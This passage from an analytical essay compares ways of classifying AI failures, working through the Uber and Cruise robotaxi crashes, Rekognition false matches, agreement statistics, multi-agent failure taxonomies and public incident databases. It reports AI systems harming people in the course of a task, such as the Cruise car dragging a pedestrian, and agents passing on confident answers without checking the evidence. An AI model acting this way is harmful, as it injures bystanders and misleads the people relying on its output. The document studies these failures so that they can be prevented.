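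Nothing in the NTSB's account indicates that the computers ran out of time. The software had 4.4 seconds between the first detection and the emergency, and it revised its conclusions repeatedly, sometimes within a tenth of a second. On a faster computer, it would still have disregarded the old positions and predicted that a bicycle would follow the lane. These flaws count as "insufficient" processing only if the term is loose enough to cover almost any flaw in the logic. The deliberate one-second pause comes closest to slow processing, but removing it alone would have made little difference.

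An earlier paper by the same authors, Banerjee and Chanda, was closer to the NTSB's findings. They discussed the crash together with the Las Vegas shuttle, under omissions in which the designers had not prepared a response to a situation. Both papers cite an NBC News article with a headline about the car's failure to recognise that pedestrians jaywalk, so they had evidence of an omitted situation even without the NTSB's technical timeline.

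### Needless braking and missed hazards

Chanda and Banerjee are right that developers have to balance needless braking against missed hazards. Uber introduced the one-second delay because it was concerned that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres.

This concern was reasonable. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars were involved in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not say how many of those 25 followed needless braking.

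However, delaying braking to avoid false alarms used up nearly all the distance that remained, since a car at 43 mph travels 19 metres in one second. Uber could have had the software brake moderately while it checked the hazard. Braking at 3 m/s² for one second reduces the speed by about 7 mph, and the car can release the brakes if the alarm proves false. Under the alarm threshold formula, moderate braking is justified at a lower probability of danger than full braking because a false alarm does less harm.

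After the crash, Uber removed the delay and reported no increase in false alarms. But it had also reduced its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 mph. Braking distance increases with the square of the speed, so a car braking at 7 m/s² needs about 29 metres to stop from 45 mph and 9 metres from 25 mph. A slower car can therefore observe an uncertain object for longer before it has to decide. This makes Uber's result weak evidence that the new software could avoid both kinds of error at the old speed.

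In their 2020 paper, Banerjee and Chanda recommend keeping an engineer or emergency driver in the car until developers are confident it is safe. The Uber car already had such a person, but the recommendation works only if somebody makes sure the driver is watching the road. When Uber resumed testing, it put two people in each car and installed a camera system that alerted drivers who looked away for several seconds.

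### The Cruise taxi in San Francisco

Cruise said it hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its response to the San Francisco crash and the engineering firm Exponent to analyse the technical causes. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combined the two published reviews into one timeline. He notes that Exponent's analysis contains redactions and that both reviews excluded safety engineering practices. Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients include Cruise and General Motors.

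On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Cruise car with no driver or passengers pulled away from a traffic light alongside a Nissan with a human driver. A woman was crossing the road ahead against the pedestrian signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane and then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her, and she ended up in front of the Cruise car.

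| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | What the Cruise car did | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 to −5.3 | Accelerated while the woman crossed its lane | Commission |
| −4.8 | Predicted that her path could meet the Nissan's, but did not consider a collision | Omission |
| −2.0 | Stopped tracking her reliably after the Nissan had hit her | Omission |
| −0.78 | Did not brake when she entered its lane | Omission |
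| 0 | Hit her and misread the impact as a side collision | Commission |
| 1.83 | Started moving again with her underneath | Commission |

Exponent found that the car could have stopped before the first impact if it had started braking when the woman entered its lane, 0.78 seconds earlier. It sent the command to brake about half a second after she entered. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports Exponent's conclusion that the car could not have predicted the accident. The two findings are compatible because the car could have avoided the woman by reacting immediately, without predicting where the Nissan would throw her.

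Koopman also criticises the car's earlier acceleration. It gained 8 mph while she was in its lane because the software predicted that she would be out of the way in time. California's traffic rules require drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to take due care and slow down, or take other necessary action. This requirement predates the crash, so the criticism does not depend on hindsight.

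The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact and started moving again about a twentieth of a second later. Its software was moving it to a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop meant to reduce the risk of a crash. The car dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 metres), at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

Exponent found that the car failed to detect where the woman was, and that it misidentified both the part of the car that had hit her and its own location. The car was close to or over the woman, where its own body blocked the lidar's view, but its left-hand camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. Because this information was available but unused, OP1 is a reasonable code for the failure to recognise her. The car eventually stopped because her body made a wheel slip and the software detected abnormal motion. Otherwise, it might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

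The drive to the side of the road was a commission error that roughly fits CO4, bad interaction with people. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) notes that Cruise could have avoided the dragging by making the car wait for remote confirmation before moving after a crash with a pedestrian. This is the best repair, but it falls under OO4 because it adds a way of deciding what to do that the system lacked.

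Waiting would have worked even if the software still had not located the woman. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds and could see and hear what had happened, but by then the car was already pulling over. The car would have needed to wait after any collision that might involve a person, because the software had misclassified this one as a side impact. The software had recently been tracking a pedestrian a few feet away, which was a good reason for caution.

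Staying still can also cause problems. Cruise was already in conflict with the city over cars that obstructed emergency services and traffic, so it had a reason to clear the road after a minor collision. The choice resembles the one between needless braking and missed hazards. Blocking a lane for the minute or so that a remote employee needs is normally much less harmful than moving with a person underneath the car.

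### Testing the diagnosis against the repair

A repair can test a diagnosis if it changes only the suspected cause. Cruise recalled its driving software on 7 November 2023, according to NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator. Cruise described a specific defect, in which a car may try to pull over after a collision when it should remain stationary.

This diagnosis explains the dragging but not the first impact. NHTSA investigated more broadly whether Cruise cars were exercising appropriate caution around pedestrians. The investigation followed two reports of crashes with pedestrians, and NHTSA also identified two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. Fixing the pull-over function would stop cars from moving off with somebody underneath, but they could still accelerate towards people in crosswalks. Cruise shut down its public taxi service for an extended period, so the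 repair was not immediately tested in ordinary traffic.

Uber's repair covered more of the suspected causes, which makes its result harder to interpret. The company simulated the Tempe crash with its September 2018 software. According to the NTSB, the new version correctly labelled Herzberg a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and predicted that she would cross the road. It began braking more than four seconds before that time, and the simulated car did not hit her.

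The result supports the diagnosis that the old software failed to recognise a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, but it provides little evidence about the other repairs. Because the new software labelled Herzberg correctly so early, the simulation did not show whether keeping her old positions would have compensated for further changes of label. The software also braked too early to need the new rules for last-second emergencies. To test those repairs, Uber would have had to make the simulated software mislabel her again and then switch on one change at a time.

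## How reliably failures can be assigned to a cause

Even with second-by-second records, some errors in the Uber and Cruise crashes fitted more than one code. Most incidents leave much less evidence, so the code depends more on the person who chooses it. A classification is reliable if people independently reviewing the same evidence choose the same code. It is valid if the code names the real cause, so that a repair aimed at that cause works. Reliability doesn't guarantee validity, because two analysts who share a mistaken assumption can agree on the wrong code.

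### Hollnagel's four objections

Nuclear engineers were debating omission and commission long before Chanda and Banerjee applied the terms to AI. To estimate the risk of an accident, they draw an event tree, which starts with a fault, such as a leaking pipe, and branches at each action the operators need to take. Suppose an operator has to open valve A. On one branch the valve is open, on the other it is still closed, and specialists in human reliability analysis estimate the probability of each. The second branch represents an omission. If the operator commits an error of commission by opening valve B instead, the tree has no branch for that action.

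In *Looking for errors of omission and commission*, Hollnagel (2000) argued that the terms "omission" and "commission" are a by-product of the event tree and gave four reasons why they are insufficient for human reliability analysis. The valves can illustrate all four reasons.

1. The pair does not distinguish between how an error shows itself and what caused it. Valve A stays closed whether the operator forgot it, misread its label or believed it was already open.
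2. It names classes of wrong action and not specific instances. "Error of commission" could mean opening valve B or switching off a pump, which differ in probability and in consequences.
3. It provides no unique way of classifying an event. An operator who opens valve B instead of valve A has left out one action and added another.
4. The errors that are not omissions are too diverse to form a category of their own.

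Hollnagel's 1993 list, reproduced by Bolton (2017), shows some of this diversity. It includes starting or finishing an action too early or too late, and jumping forwards or backwards in a sequence. Leaving an action out is just one item, and "commission" would have to cover all the others.

### Predicting how operators will fail

Hollnagel proposed replacing the categories of omission and commission with error modes, which are specific ways an action can go wrong, such as happening too late. He tested a system for predicting them in a simulator experiment, and 68% of the predictions were correct. In *Error mode prediction* (1999), he had reported more than 70% correct predictions for professional nuclear operators using different types of alarm systems in a full-scale simulator. How much the predictions covered depended critically on how thoroughly the analysts had studied the task beforehand.

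The 68% figure is hard to judge without knowing how common each error mode was. If six out of ten errors were late actions, someone who always predicted "too late" would be right 60% of the time. If eight modes were equally common, someone who always predicted the same one would be right only 12.5% of the time, and 68% would be impressive.

*A Simulator Study of CREAM to Predict Cognitive Errors* (2003) describes a later, less successful test, at Halden in Norway, of the method that Hollnagel had used in 1999. The researchers predicted the most likely error mode at several points in two difficult fault scenarios, and 15 different operators then went through each scenario. A team scored the errors using video, eye-tracking, the operators' commentary and an expert's remarks. The scorers had no substantive knowledge of the method or the experiment, which made the test stricter. Some predictions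 were right, but the results were generally less encouraging than those of a previous Halden study, and the researchers concluded that the method needed more work before it could be reliable.

Specialists also kept using the old terms. *Review of advances in human reliability analysis of errors of commission* (Reer, 2007) covered several new methods for analysing such errors, including Hollnagel's own. Reer defined them narrowly, as inappropriate actions under abnormal operating conditions. With this definition, analysts know which actions to look for, but the category is still just as diverse.

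### Categories as a guide to thinking

Chanda and Banerjee describe their categories as useful for guiding thinking, not as "airtight containers", which partly answers Hollnagel. This reply works best against the objection that an event has no unique classification. An engineer who considers the Las Vegas shuttle under OI1, CP2 and OO4 in turn has three possible repairs, and it does no harm if all three codes fit. The reply fails when somebody counts the codes, because if several fit most incidents, the share of input errors in a collection depends on the analyst's habits as well as on the incidents.

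The table divides commissions into 14 causes, which deals fairly well with the objection that commission is a catch-all. Its codes are more specific than "omission" and "commission" alone, but each still covers a class of failures. "Noise not blocked", for example, doesn't identify the sound that woke the speaker, so an analyst has to record that separately.

The objection about manifestation and cause is more serious, and allowing loose boundaries doesn't answer it. Most of the input and processing codes name a cause, but CO1 to CO4 name only where the failure appeared. Filing the chatbot Tay under "bad interaction with people", for example, does not identify what Microsoft should repair, so the analyst still has to find the cause.

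### Rekognition's false matches

A single failure can fit several codes. In 2018, the American Civil Liberties Union reported that Amazon's Rekognition tool had falsely matched 28 members of the US Congress with police mugshots. A false match is a false positive, so it looks like a commission error whatever its cause. Chanda and Banerjee classified the failure as an omission in 2020 and as a commission (CP2) in 2022, and the evidence and remedies in their second paper also support other codes.

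| Suspected cause | Repair | Code |
|---|---|---|
| The training data contain too few faces of some groups. | Add more of these faces. | OI5 |
| Facial features cast less visible shadows on darker skin, so the picture loses detail. | Change the camera settings or process the picture first. | CI1 |
| The tool's face template relies on measurements that vary mainly among white men. | Change the template. | CP2 |
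| The police treat a match as sufficient grounds for an arrest. | Require detectives to check it. | OO4 |

The explanation involving shadows comes from a reader's comment on a news article, and Chanda and Banerjee quote it as speculation. They have better evidence for training data as a cause. A US government study tested 189 face-recognition algorithms from 99 developers on 18 million photographs. Depending on the algorithm and the type of search, Asian and African American people were up to 100 times as likely as white men to be misidentified. When the developer was based in Asia, the algorithm's accuracy on Asian faces was closer to its accuracy on white ones, which suggested to members of the study team that the training data mattered.

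Under the order rule, an analyst would have to exclude OI5 and CI1 before choosing CP2, and the study makes OI5 hard to exclude. But it doesn't establish OI5 for Rekognition, because Amazon declined to take part and developers in different countries may also have designed their algorithms differently. Amazon could distinguish OI5 from CP2 by retraining the same template on equal numbers of faces from each group. If the difference in error rates disappeared, the code would be OI5, but if most of it remained, CP2 would be more plausible.

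OO4 concerns a different part of the failure. Police in Michigan arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, and held him overnight after face-recognition software matched him with pictures of a suspected shoplifter. Anyone who compared him with the pictures could see that they showed someone else. A better template would have made the false match less likely, but a proper check by detectives could have prevented the arrest even with the existing software.

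### The driver who scratched his face

The Chinese traffic camera case is simpler, because the picture sent with the driver's notification clearly showed an empty hand. Banerjee and Chanda classified this failure as a wrong interpretation of the input in 2020, but in 2022 they classified it as OI4, which means that the system did not take in all the important information.

Recognising what is in a picture is the model's job, so it belongs to the processing stage, though the code can be defended if "taking in" includes recognition. Chanda and Banerjee's own analysis also points to the logic, because they observe that the driver's fingers could not have reached certain parts of his cheek with a phone in the way. They want the system to learn that two objects cannot occupy the same space. A system that ignores this rule draws the wrong conclusion from a picture that contains everything it needs,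 and that failure is OP1.

Their other suggestion is to analyse video instead of a single photograph. Movement would probably help to distinguish scratching from phoning, and a system that needed movement but received only a photograph would lack a channel of information (OI3). The developers could check whether the system needs video the way Shin tested the radiology models, by changing only the request and asking whether the hand contains an object. A correct answer would show that the system did not need video, but a wrong one could result from poor training or a weak model.

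The city cancelled the fine after the driver complained. A person checking the photograph before the notification went out could have done the same, so OO4 would also identify a useful fix. An engineer may want to make several of these fixes, but a statistician who needs one code per incident has to choose among OI3, OI4, OP1 and OO4, and that choice determines whether the failure is assigned to the input, processing or output stage.

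### Measuring agreement

To find out how much codes depend on the analyst, researchers can ask two people to code the same incidents separately. The share of identical answers is easy to calculate but misleading, because some answers will match by luck. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

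Suppose two analysts label 100 incidents as omissions or commissions and agree on 70. The first labels 60 of the 100 as omissions and the second labels 50. If they had assigned labels at random in these proportions, both would have chosen "omission" in 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of cases and "commission" in 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%. Chance agreement is therefore 50%, and κ is (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4.

Analysts can give identical answers more often and still have a lower κ. If both analysts call 90% of incidents omissions, they would agree on 82% of them by chance alone, so agreement on 85% gives a κ of only 0.17. This matters for the 28 causes because the order rule favours input codes. Two analysts who stop at the input stage for nearly every incident will usually agree on the stage, even if they understand little about the failures.

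κ also depends on the number of categories. With two equally common labels, 80% agreement gives a κ of 0.60. With 28 equally common codes, chance agreement is below 4%, so 50% agreement gives a κ of 0.48. A fair test of the table would therefore report κ separately for the type of error, the stage and the exact code. It would also use analysts who did not help design the table and who worked from the same written evidence.

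Chanda and Banerjee's two papers allow a very small check of whether the same people classify an incident the same way twice. Both papers classify six of the same incidents as either omissions or commissions: the shuttle, the Uber crash, the Face ID trick with glasses and tape, the two Amazon Echo cases and Rekognition. Five kept the same classification, and Rekognition changed from an omission to a commission. Four of the six were omissions in the 2020 paper and three in the 2022 paper, so chance agreement is 50% and κ is 0.67.

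This number has almost no statistical weight, since one more change would reduce it to about a third. It is also probably too favourable, because the authors knew their earlier answers. The check leaves out the incidents that had no type in the 2020 paper, and their grouping changed considerably. The Siri ambulance and traffic camera incidents were in the same group in 2020 but were assigned to different stages two years later. The incidents involving the boy's iPhone and the Boeing 737 MAX were both first classified as hardware failures, but one was later classified as an omission and the other as a commission.

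### Agreement about failures of AI agents

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) presents a taxonomy of failures in multi-agent systems, where several language models divide up a task and send one another messages. Cemri and colleagues developed the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) from 150 traces, which are records of everything the agents wrote and did. MAST has 14 failure modes in three groups: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. Agreement among the experts who tested it reached a κ of 0.88.

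That is very high agreement, but the conditions were favourable. Three experts labelled 15 traces after the team had repeatedly revised its definitions to remove disagreements. The result shows that people can apply MAST consistently once they have learned it together, but it is weaker evidence that someone who has only read the definitions could do the same.

For most of the work, the team used a language model to label more than 1,600 traces instead of training more people. According to *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), this automatic annotator matched the experts with an accuracy of 94% and a κ of 0.77. These figures imply a chance agreement of about 74%, likely because a trace shows only a few of the 14 modes, so an annotator who answers "absent" is usually right. The annotator therefore looks better on accuracy than on κ.

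*Ask Your Advisor* applied MAST to failed runs of agents that could consult a stronger model, and found 87.5% exact agreement on the main label for each run. This percentage is not corrected for chance, so it isn't comparable with the κ of 0.77. The researchers also recorded additional failure modes in the same runs, so a single label would have left out part of what went wrong. They caution that several modes can occur only if agents communicate. A system whose agents never exchange messages will have none of these failures, even if it works badly.

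New cases don't always fit an existing failure category. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares three of its own case studies with the failure modes in MAST. In one, the agents' criticism of one another suppressed a minority view, which counts as a communication breakdown. In another, later agents gave a confident probability without checking whether earlier ones had found any substantial evidence, which counts as inadequate checking. In the third, the agents sought a consensus and anchored on a midpoint, which did not correspond cleanly to any single mode. Three cases are too few to show how common such misfits are, but an agreement study may not reveal them if annotators can choose only from the existing labels.

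Automatic annotators can also disagree among themselves. *MAESTRO* (2026) asked three additional language models to classify a multi-agent system's failures, given its final response and the correct answer. Even with the same inputs and definitions, the models could differ on the detailed cause. Some of this disagreement may have come from gaps in the evidence they received. Someone watching a run can see that it never finishes, but the final response may not show this.

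### Finding the responsible step

A developer repairing a multi-agent system needs to know where and how it went wrong. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether language models could identify the responsible agent and the decisive step. They collected 184 failures from 127 systems trying to answer practical questions, often by searching the web. Three experts spent 84 hours annotating the failures, or nearly half an hour on each.

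Zhang and colleagues call an agent's error decisive if the run failed but would have succeeded had the agent taken a correct action at that step. If several errors meet this condition, the earliest one is the decisive error.

The modified run also adjusts the later actions "to ensure correctness", so the definition, taken literally, would make the first mistake in nearly every run decisive. Suppose an agent misspells a file name at step 3, corrects it at step 4 and then misreads a table at step 20. A modified run that fixed the spelling and every later action would succeed, so the misspelling would count as decisive even though it did no harm. The annotators were instead supposed to choose the most serious mistakes, which requires judgement. They read the logs and visited websites to see what information had been available, but they were unsure about 15–30% of their first answers and settled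 these by discussion.

The researchers tried three ways of using a model to find the mistake that caused a failure. The model read the whole log at once, read it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly decided which half of the log contained the mistake. Reading the whole log at once worked best for identifying the agent responsible, and reading step by step worked best for identifying the exact step.

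| | Responsible agent | Decisive step |
|---|---|---|
| Best method's accuracy | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Random guessing | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Accuracy corrected for chance | 0.41 | 0.03 |

The accuracy figures are averages for GPT-4o across two types of system, with and without access to the correct answer. The last row applies the formula for κ, with random guessing as the chance level. By this measure, the model was moderately good at finding the agent but barely better than guessing at finding the step. In systems with short logs, it was worse than guessing at finding the step when it read the whole log at once.

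Longer logs made the task harder, and in a system with up to 130 steps, accuracy in identifying the decisive step approached zero for the longest runs. An approximate location is sometimes enough for developers. For that system, reading the whole log at once located the failure within five steps of the annotated one in 43% of cases. Combining two methods raised accuracy for the exact step to 12.3%, from 7.9% for the better method alone, but required much more computation.

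These results date from 2025, and newer models may do better. The researchers also tested two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, which did not consistently outperform GPT-4o. Improvement will be hard to measure beyond a certain point because the answers in the data set depend on the experts' judgement. In Wang and colleagues' later study, the earliest fault often came before the step that annotators considered decisive, so a model could score badly by correctly identifying the earliest fault instead of the decisive step.

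Attribution worked better across a system's failures as a whole than for individual failures. In the one system with enough failures to compare, all three methods correctly identified the agent responsible for the most failures. Individual mistakes can partly cancel out in a total, as long as the method does not consistently pick the same wrong agent. A developer might therefore use automatic attribution to decide which agent to examine first, but should check an individual failure before repairing anything.

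### Replacing one component

Zhang and colleagues' definition describes an experiment that their annotators only imagined. In 2017, the computer scientist Besmira Nushi and colleagues described how to run a similar experiment on a system with separate components. Their example was a program that captions photographs. One component recognises what is in the picture, another writes candidate sentences, and a third chooses the best one. People correct the output of one component, the remaining components run on the corrected version, and people then judge whether the final caption has improved.

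The repair test consists of correcting the list of objects and checking whether the caption improves. If the caption is now good, the later components were working and the fault lay in recognition. If it is still bad, there must be another fault later in the system. The test doesn't require anyone to decide in advance whether the fault was an omission or a commission.

The results may still not point to a single cause. In this invented example, researchers correct two of the components for 1,000 photographs.

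| Corrected component | Good captions |
|---|---|
| None | 400 |
| Object recognition | 500 |
| Sentence writing | 480 |
| Both | 750 |

Correcting recognition adds 100 good captions if it is done first, but 270 if it is done after correcting the sentences. Averaging the two orders gives 185 for recognition and 165 for sentence writing, which add up to the total gain of 350. This is a fair way to divide the credit, but it doesn't identify why any particular caption failed. If no correction makes a good caption bad, at least 170 captions needed both corrections, and a single code for each would leave out one of its causes.

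Nushi and colleagues also warned that improving one component can make the whole system worse. A caption-writing component trained on incomplete lists of objects may produce clumsy captions when given a complete one. An analyst could then wrongly conclude that object recognition was not at fault. Correcting several components together helps to detect this, but the number of combinations doubles with each additional component, so three components need eight tests and ten need 1,024.

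The method requires access to the system and a point where researchers can replace its data. A camera program that is a single neural network has no separate list of objects to correct, but researchers can still change its input, as Menz and colleagues did with their AI scribe.

Some accidents have no faulty component. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points out that harm can arise from interactions between controllers even when each works as designed, so testing individual components can't replace testing the whole system. Suppose two delivery robots meet in a corridor and each tries to give way by moving to the same side of the corridor. Replacing either robot with a perfect copy would leave them blocked. A rule for both robots, such as always keeping to the right, would fix this.

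### Two other ways to classify the Cruise crash

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson, is a method for finding hazards in this kind of interaction. Analysts first define the losses they want to prevent and draw a diagram of who controls what, including people. They then ask when each control action would be unsafe. STPA has four categories of unsafe control action, and the Cruise crash includes an example of each.

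| Unsafe control action | In the Cruise crash |
|---|---|
| Not giving a necessary command | The car did not slow down while the woman crossed its lane. |
| Giving a harmful command | It pulled over with her underneath. |
| Giving a command too early, too late or in the wrong order | It began to brake about half a second after she had entered its lane again. |
| Stopping a command too soon or continuing it too long | It stood still for only about a twentieth of a second after the collision. |

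The first two forms are close to omission and commission. The other two give timing and duration errors their own categories, since these errors could otherwise count as either omission or commission depending on how they are described. For example, a late brake command is an omission until it arrives, and driving off too soon can be described as moving too early or failing to wait.

STPA can give the same event more than one label. If a car moves after a collision, the movement can be described as pulling over or as ending the stop too soon. This causes little trouble because STPA's purpose is to write a safety requirement for each unsafe action, and both descriptions lead to the requirement that the car stay still until somebody has confirmed that it may move. Overlapping labels would be a problem for an analyst who counted unsafe actions, as they are for one who counts cause codes.

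STPA better preserves Hollnagel's distinction between manifestation and cause. Its four forms describe only the action, and analysts look for the causes in a separate step. For the decision to pull over, the causes would include the misread impact, the camera picture that the software did not use, and the missing requirement to ask remote staff. The table of 28 causes would spread these across OP1 and OO4 without recording that they all contributed to the same movement. STPA can also include as controllers the remote employees, who received their information too late to stop the car.

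In 2022, the computer scientist Deborah Raji and colleagues proposed a different taxonomy with four main groups: impossible tasks, engineering failures, failures after deployment, and makers' misrepresentations of what a product can do. The dragging would fit the engineering group as a missing safety feature, and also the post-deployment group as an unanticipated interaction with a person under the car.

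This taxonomy therefore has overlaps too, and it is less useful than STPA for identifying which command the developers should change. Its advantage is that investigators using it must consider whether the product should have been on the road and whether its makers described it honestly. For the Cruise car, an investigator would compare the company's safety claims with what the car could detect around and beneath itself, a comparison that neither the 28 causes nor the four unsafe control actions require.

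## What public incident records show and leave out

Chanda and Banerjee acknowledge that the limited public information about AI failures constrained their study. Analysts now have far more cases to choose from, with thousands in public databases. These cases are good evidence that a kind of failure happens, but poor evidence of how often or why.

### How two databases collect incidents

The AI Incident Database was inspired by aviation's practice of recording every accident. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) recalls that he started it in 2018 because companies kept repeating the same mistakes. The database defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system. Contributors submit reports, mostly news articles, and human editors group reports of the same event under one number.

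Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, counted 5,866 submissions, of which 123 named contributors sent 4,932 (84%). Most contributors submit articles they happen to come across, so the database's contents depend heavily on what a fairly small group of people reads.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a monitor that is largely automatic. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the steps:

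1. A news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day groups the articles on each event and passes on about 1,000 events that concern AI.
2. One language model discards events that seem irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, in which AI led to harm, and hazards, in which it plausibly could have.
3. The models classify each article separately, and the most common label wins. An event that began as an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles describe a hazard.
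4. Another model writes a summary and fills in details such as the country and the type of harm, using three articles from different outlets.
5. The system finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Main source | Submitted news articles | Automatic news feed |
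| Who decides what to include | Human editors | Language models |
| Near misses | Count as incidents | Count as hazards |
| Size | Numbers up to 1618 by the end of July 2026 | About 19,565 incidents and hazards in early December 2026 |

The OECD's description puts the number of new entries at about 10 a day in one place and about 30 in another. Mengesha and colleagues found 14,530 incidents and hazards in spring 2026, and the OECD listed 19,565 in December. The increase implies roughly 24 new entries a day, which is closer to the higher figure.

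The OECD monitor's twelvefold higher count does not necessarily mean it has found twelve times as many failures, because more than a third of its entries in the spring were hazards. It also collects articles on an event for only four days, so an article published later will probably become a separate entry. The AI Incident Database can undercount events, because one incident number sometimes covers a whole series of them.

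Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, combined both databases with a third, the AIAAIC Repository. They checked whether each OECD record described actual harm and merged duplicates, which left 9,001 incidents since 2016. Of these, 6,129 (68%) appeared only in the OECD monitor, so even after this cleaning, the choice of database greatly affects which failures an analyst sees.

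### When the technical cause is unknown

News reports seldom explain why a system failed. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes how the database deals with this through a classification called Goals, Methods, and Failures. Annotators record what the system was for, how it worked and what technical fault led to the harm. They mark each answer as "known" or "potential" and keep the supporting passage and their reasons. Other editors can later upgrade a potential cause to known, or downgrade it.

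The table of 28 causes doesn't mark which are known and which are potential, so Chanda and Banerjee's guess that a worn part sent a robot down an escalator looks as firm as a cause that investigators have established. Adding "known" or "potential" to each code would take little work and would let an analyst leave the guesses out of a count.

By 2024, annotators had applied the classification to only 188 of more than 750 incidents. It also covers only technical failures, and many incidents involve none. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) sorts the 148 incidents added to the database between May and July 2026 into ten groups. The three groups for scams, political manipulation and sexual imagery contain 64 incidents (43%), most of them deliberate misuse, which Chanda and Banerjee exclude.

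Some causes will remain only potential causes, whatever the rules. Paeth and colleagues point out that a company may not have kept adequate logs, or that somebody may have destroyed them. Records alone also may not show whether the harm would have happened without the AI system, because that is a question about events that never took place.

### Six failure modes in 466 incidents

*How Does AI Fail Us?* (Zhan, Sun and Miranda, 2023) analyses 466 reported incidents from 2013 to 2023. It uses computer-assisted analysis to derive categories from the incidents rather than starting with a fixed list of causes. The six resulting failure modes are artifact malfunction, artifact misuse, algorithmic bias, agency oversight, situational unresponsiveness and value misalignment.

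Judging by their names, the six modes include problems that the 28 causes leave out, such as misuse and a system having the wrong objective. But the modes give engineers less guidance. Algorithmic bias, for example, could come from too few records (OI5), a feedback loop (CI5) or unsuitable logic (CP2), and each needs a different repair.

Zhan and colleagues also link the failure modes to the tasks the AI systems performed. This part of the study depends more on the choice of incidents. One well-documented case is enough to show that a failure mode exists, but a link between modes and tasks could arise just because journalists find some combinations more interesting than others.

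### From a harm to a database entry

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harm and an entry in a database. Somebody has to notice the harm, recognise AI as its cause and create a record that survives. The record then has to reach someone who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's definition of an incident. Because an incident must pass every filter, its chance of being recorded is the product of the probabilities of passing each one. The probabilities below are invented.

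| Filter | Wrongful arrest | Wrongly rejected job applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody notices the harm | 100% | 5% |
| Somebody recognises AI as the cause | 50% | 20% |
| A record survives | 90% | 50% |
| The record reaches someone who reports it | 30% | 2% |
| The database picks up the report | 50% | 50% |
| The report fits the definition | 100% | 100% |
| Probability of an entry | 6.75% | 0.005% |

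With these figures, 100 wrongful arrests would produce about seven entries, and 20,000 wrongful rejections would produce one. A count of entries would make wrongful arrests look about seven times as common as wrongful rejections, although there were 200 times as many rejections.

According to Mengesha and colleagues, public incident records are most likely to include acute, dramatic harm to an English-speaking person who complains, and least likely to include slow harm spread over many people. Their example is a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. No single borrower can afford to sue, no journalist reports the problem, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having described the pattern.

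Editors can correct some of this, but their corrections also change the counts. Atherton noticed reports of manipulated videos around an election in Kosovo, then searched back through the local press. At least 15 of the 148 new incidents concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. The database had added 109 incidents in the previous three months, when he was running similar searches in the Balkans and elsewhere in south-eastern Europe, according to his earlier *AI Incident Roundup*. The rise from 109 to 148 is therefore partly a result of his research.

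### Counts without a number of uses

Even a complete list of incidents would not give a failure rate, because a rate also needs the number of times people used the systems. Mengesha and colleagues separate three factors that a raw count combines:

recorded incidents = uses × harm per use × share of harms recorded

Booth (2026) reported in *TIME* that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, reaching 2.25 times the 2022 number. This count alone doesn't show whether harm per use rose or fell. If the share of incidents recorded stayed the same, harm per use fell by 44% if people used AI four times as much in 2024 as in 2022, but rose by 50% if use grew by only half.

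The share of incidents that gets recorded also changes over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes two opposing biases: people report more incidents when AI attracts public attention, but each incident gets less coverage as AI becomes routine. The paper suggests, but does not measure, that the second bias is much stronger. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* also found that the share of coverage rose for some themes, fell for others and fluctuated for the rest. Fewer press reports in a given year may therefore reflect a loss of interest among journalists rather than a fall in incidents.

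The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. This share corrects for growing media interest in AI, but it does not measure incidents per use, because product launches and company results also add to AI news.

Robotaxis are an exception because their operators publish mileage. Waymo announced 100 million driverless miles in July 2025 and more than 200 million in February 2026 (cited in Mengesha et al.). If Waymo's total number of collisions had also doubled in those seven months, its collision rate per mile would not have changed.

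Where nobody publishes such figures, Mengesha and colleagues estimate harm and use separately for two periods and compare the trends. When use is rising, the problem is escalating if harm per use also rises, but existing safeguards may be working if it falls. They do not classify a problem when the plausible range for either harm or use spans more than a factor of 100.

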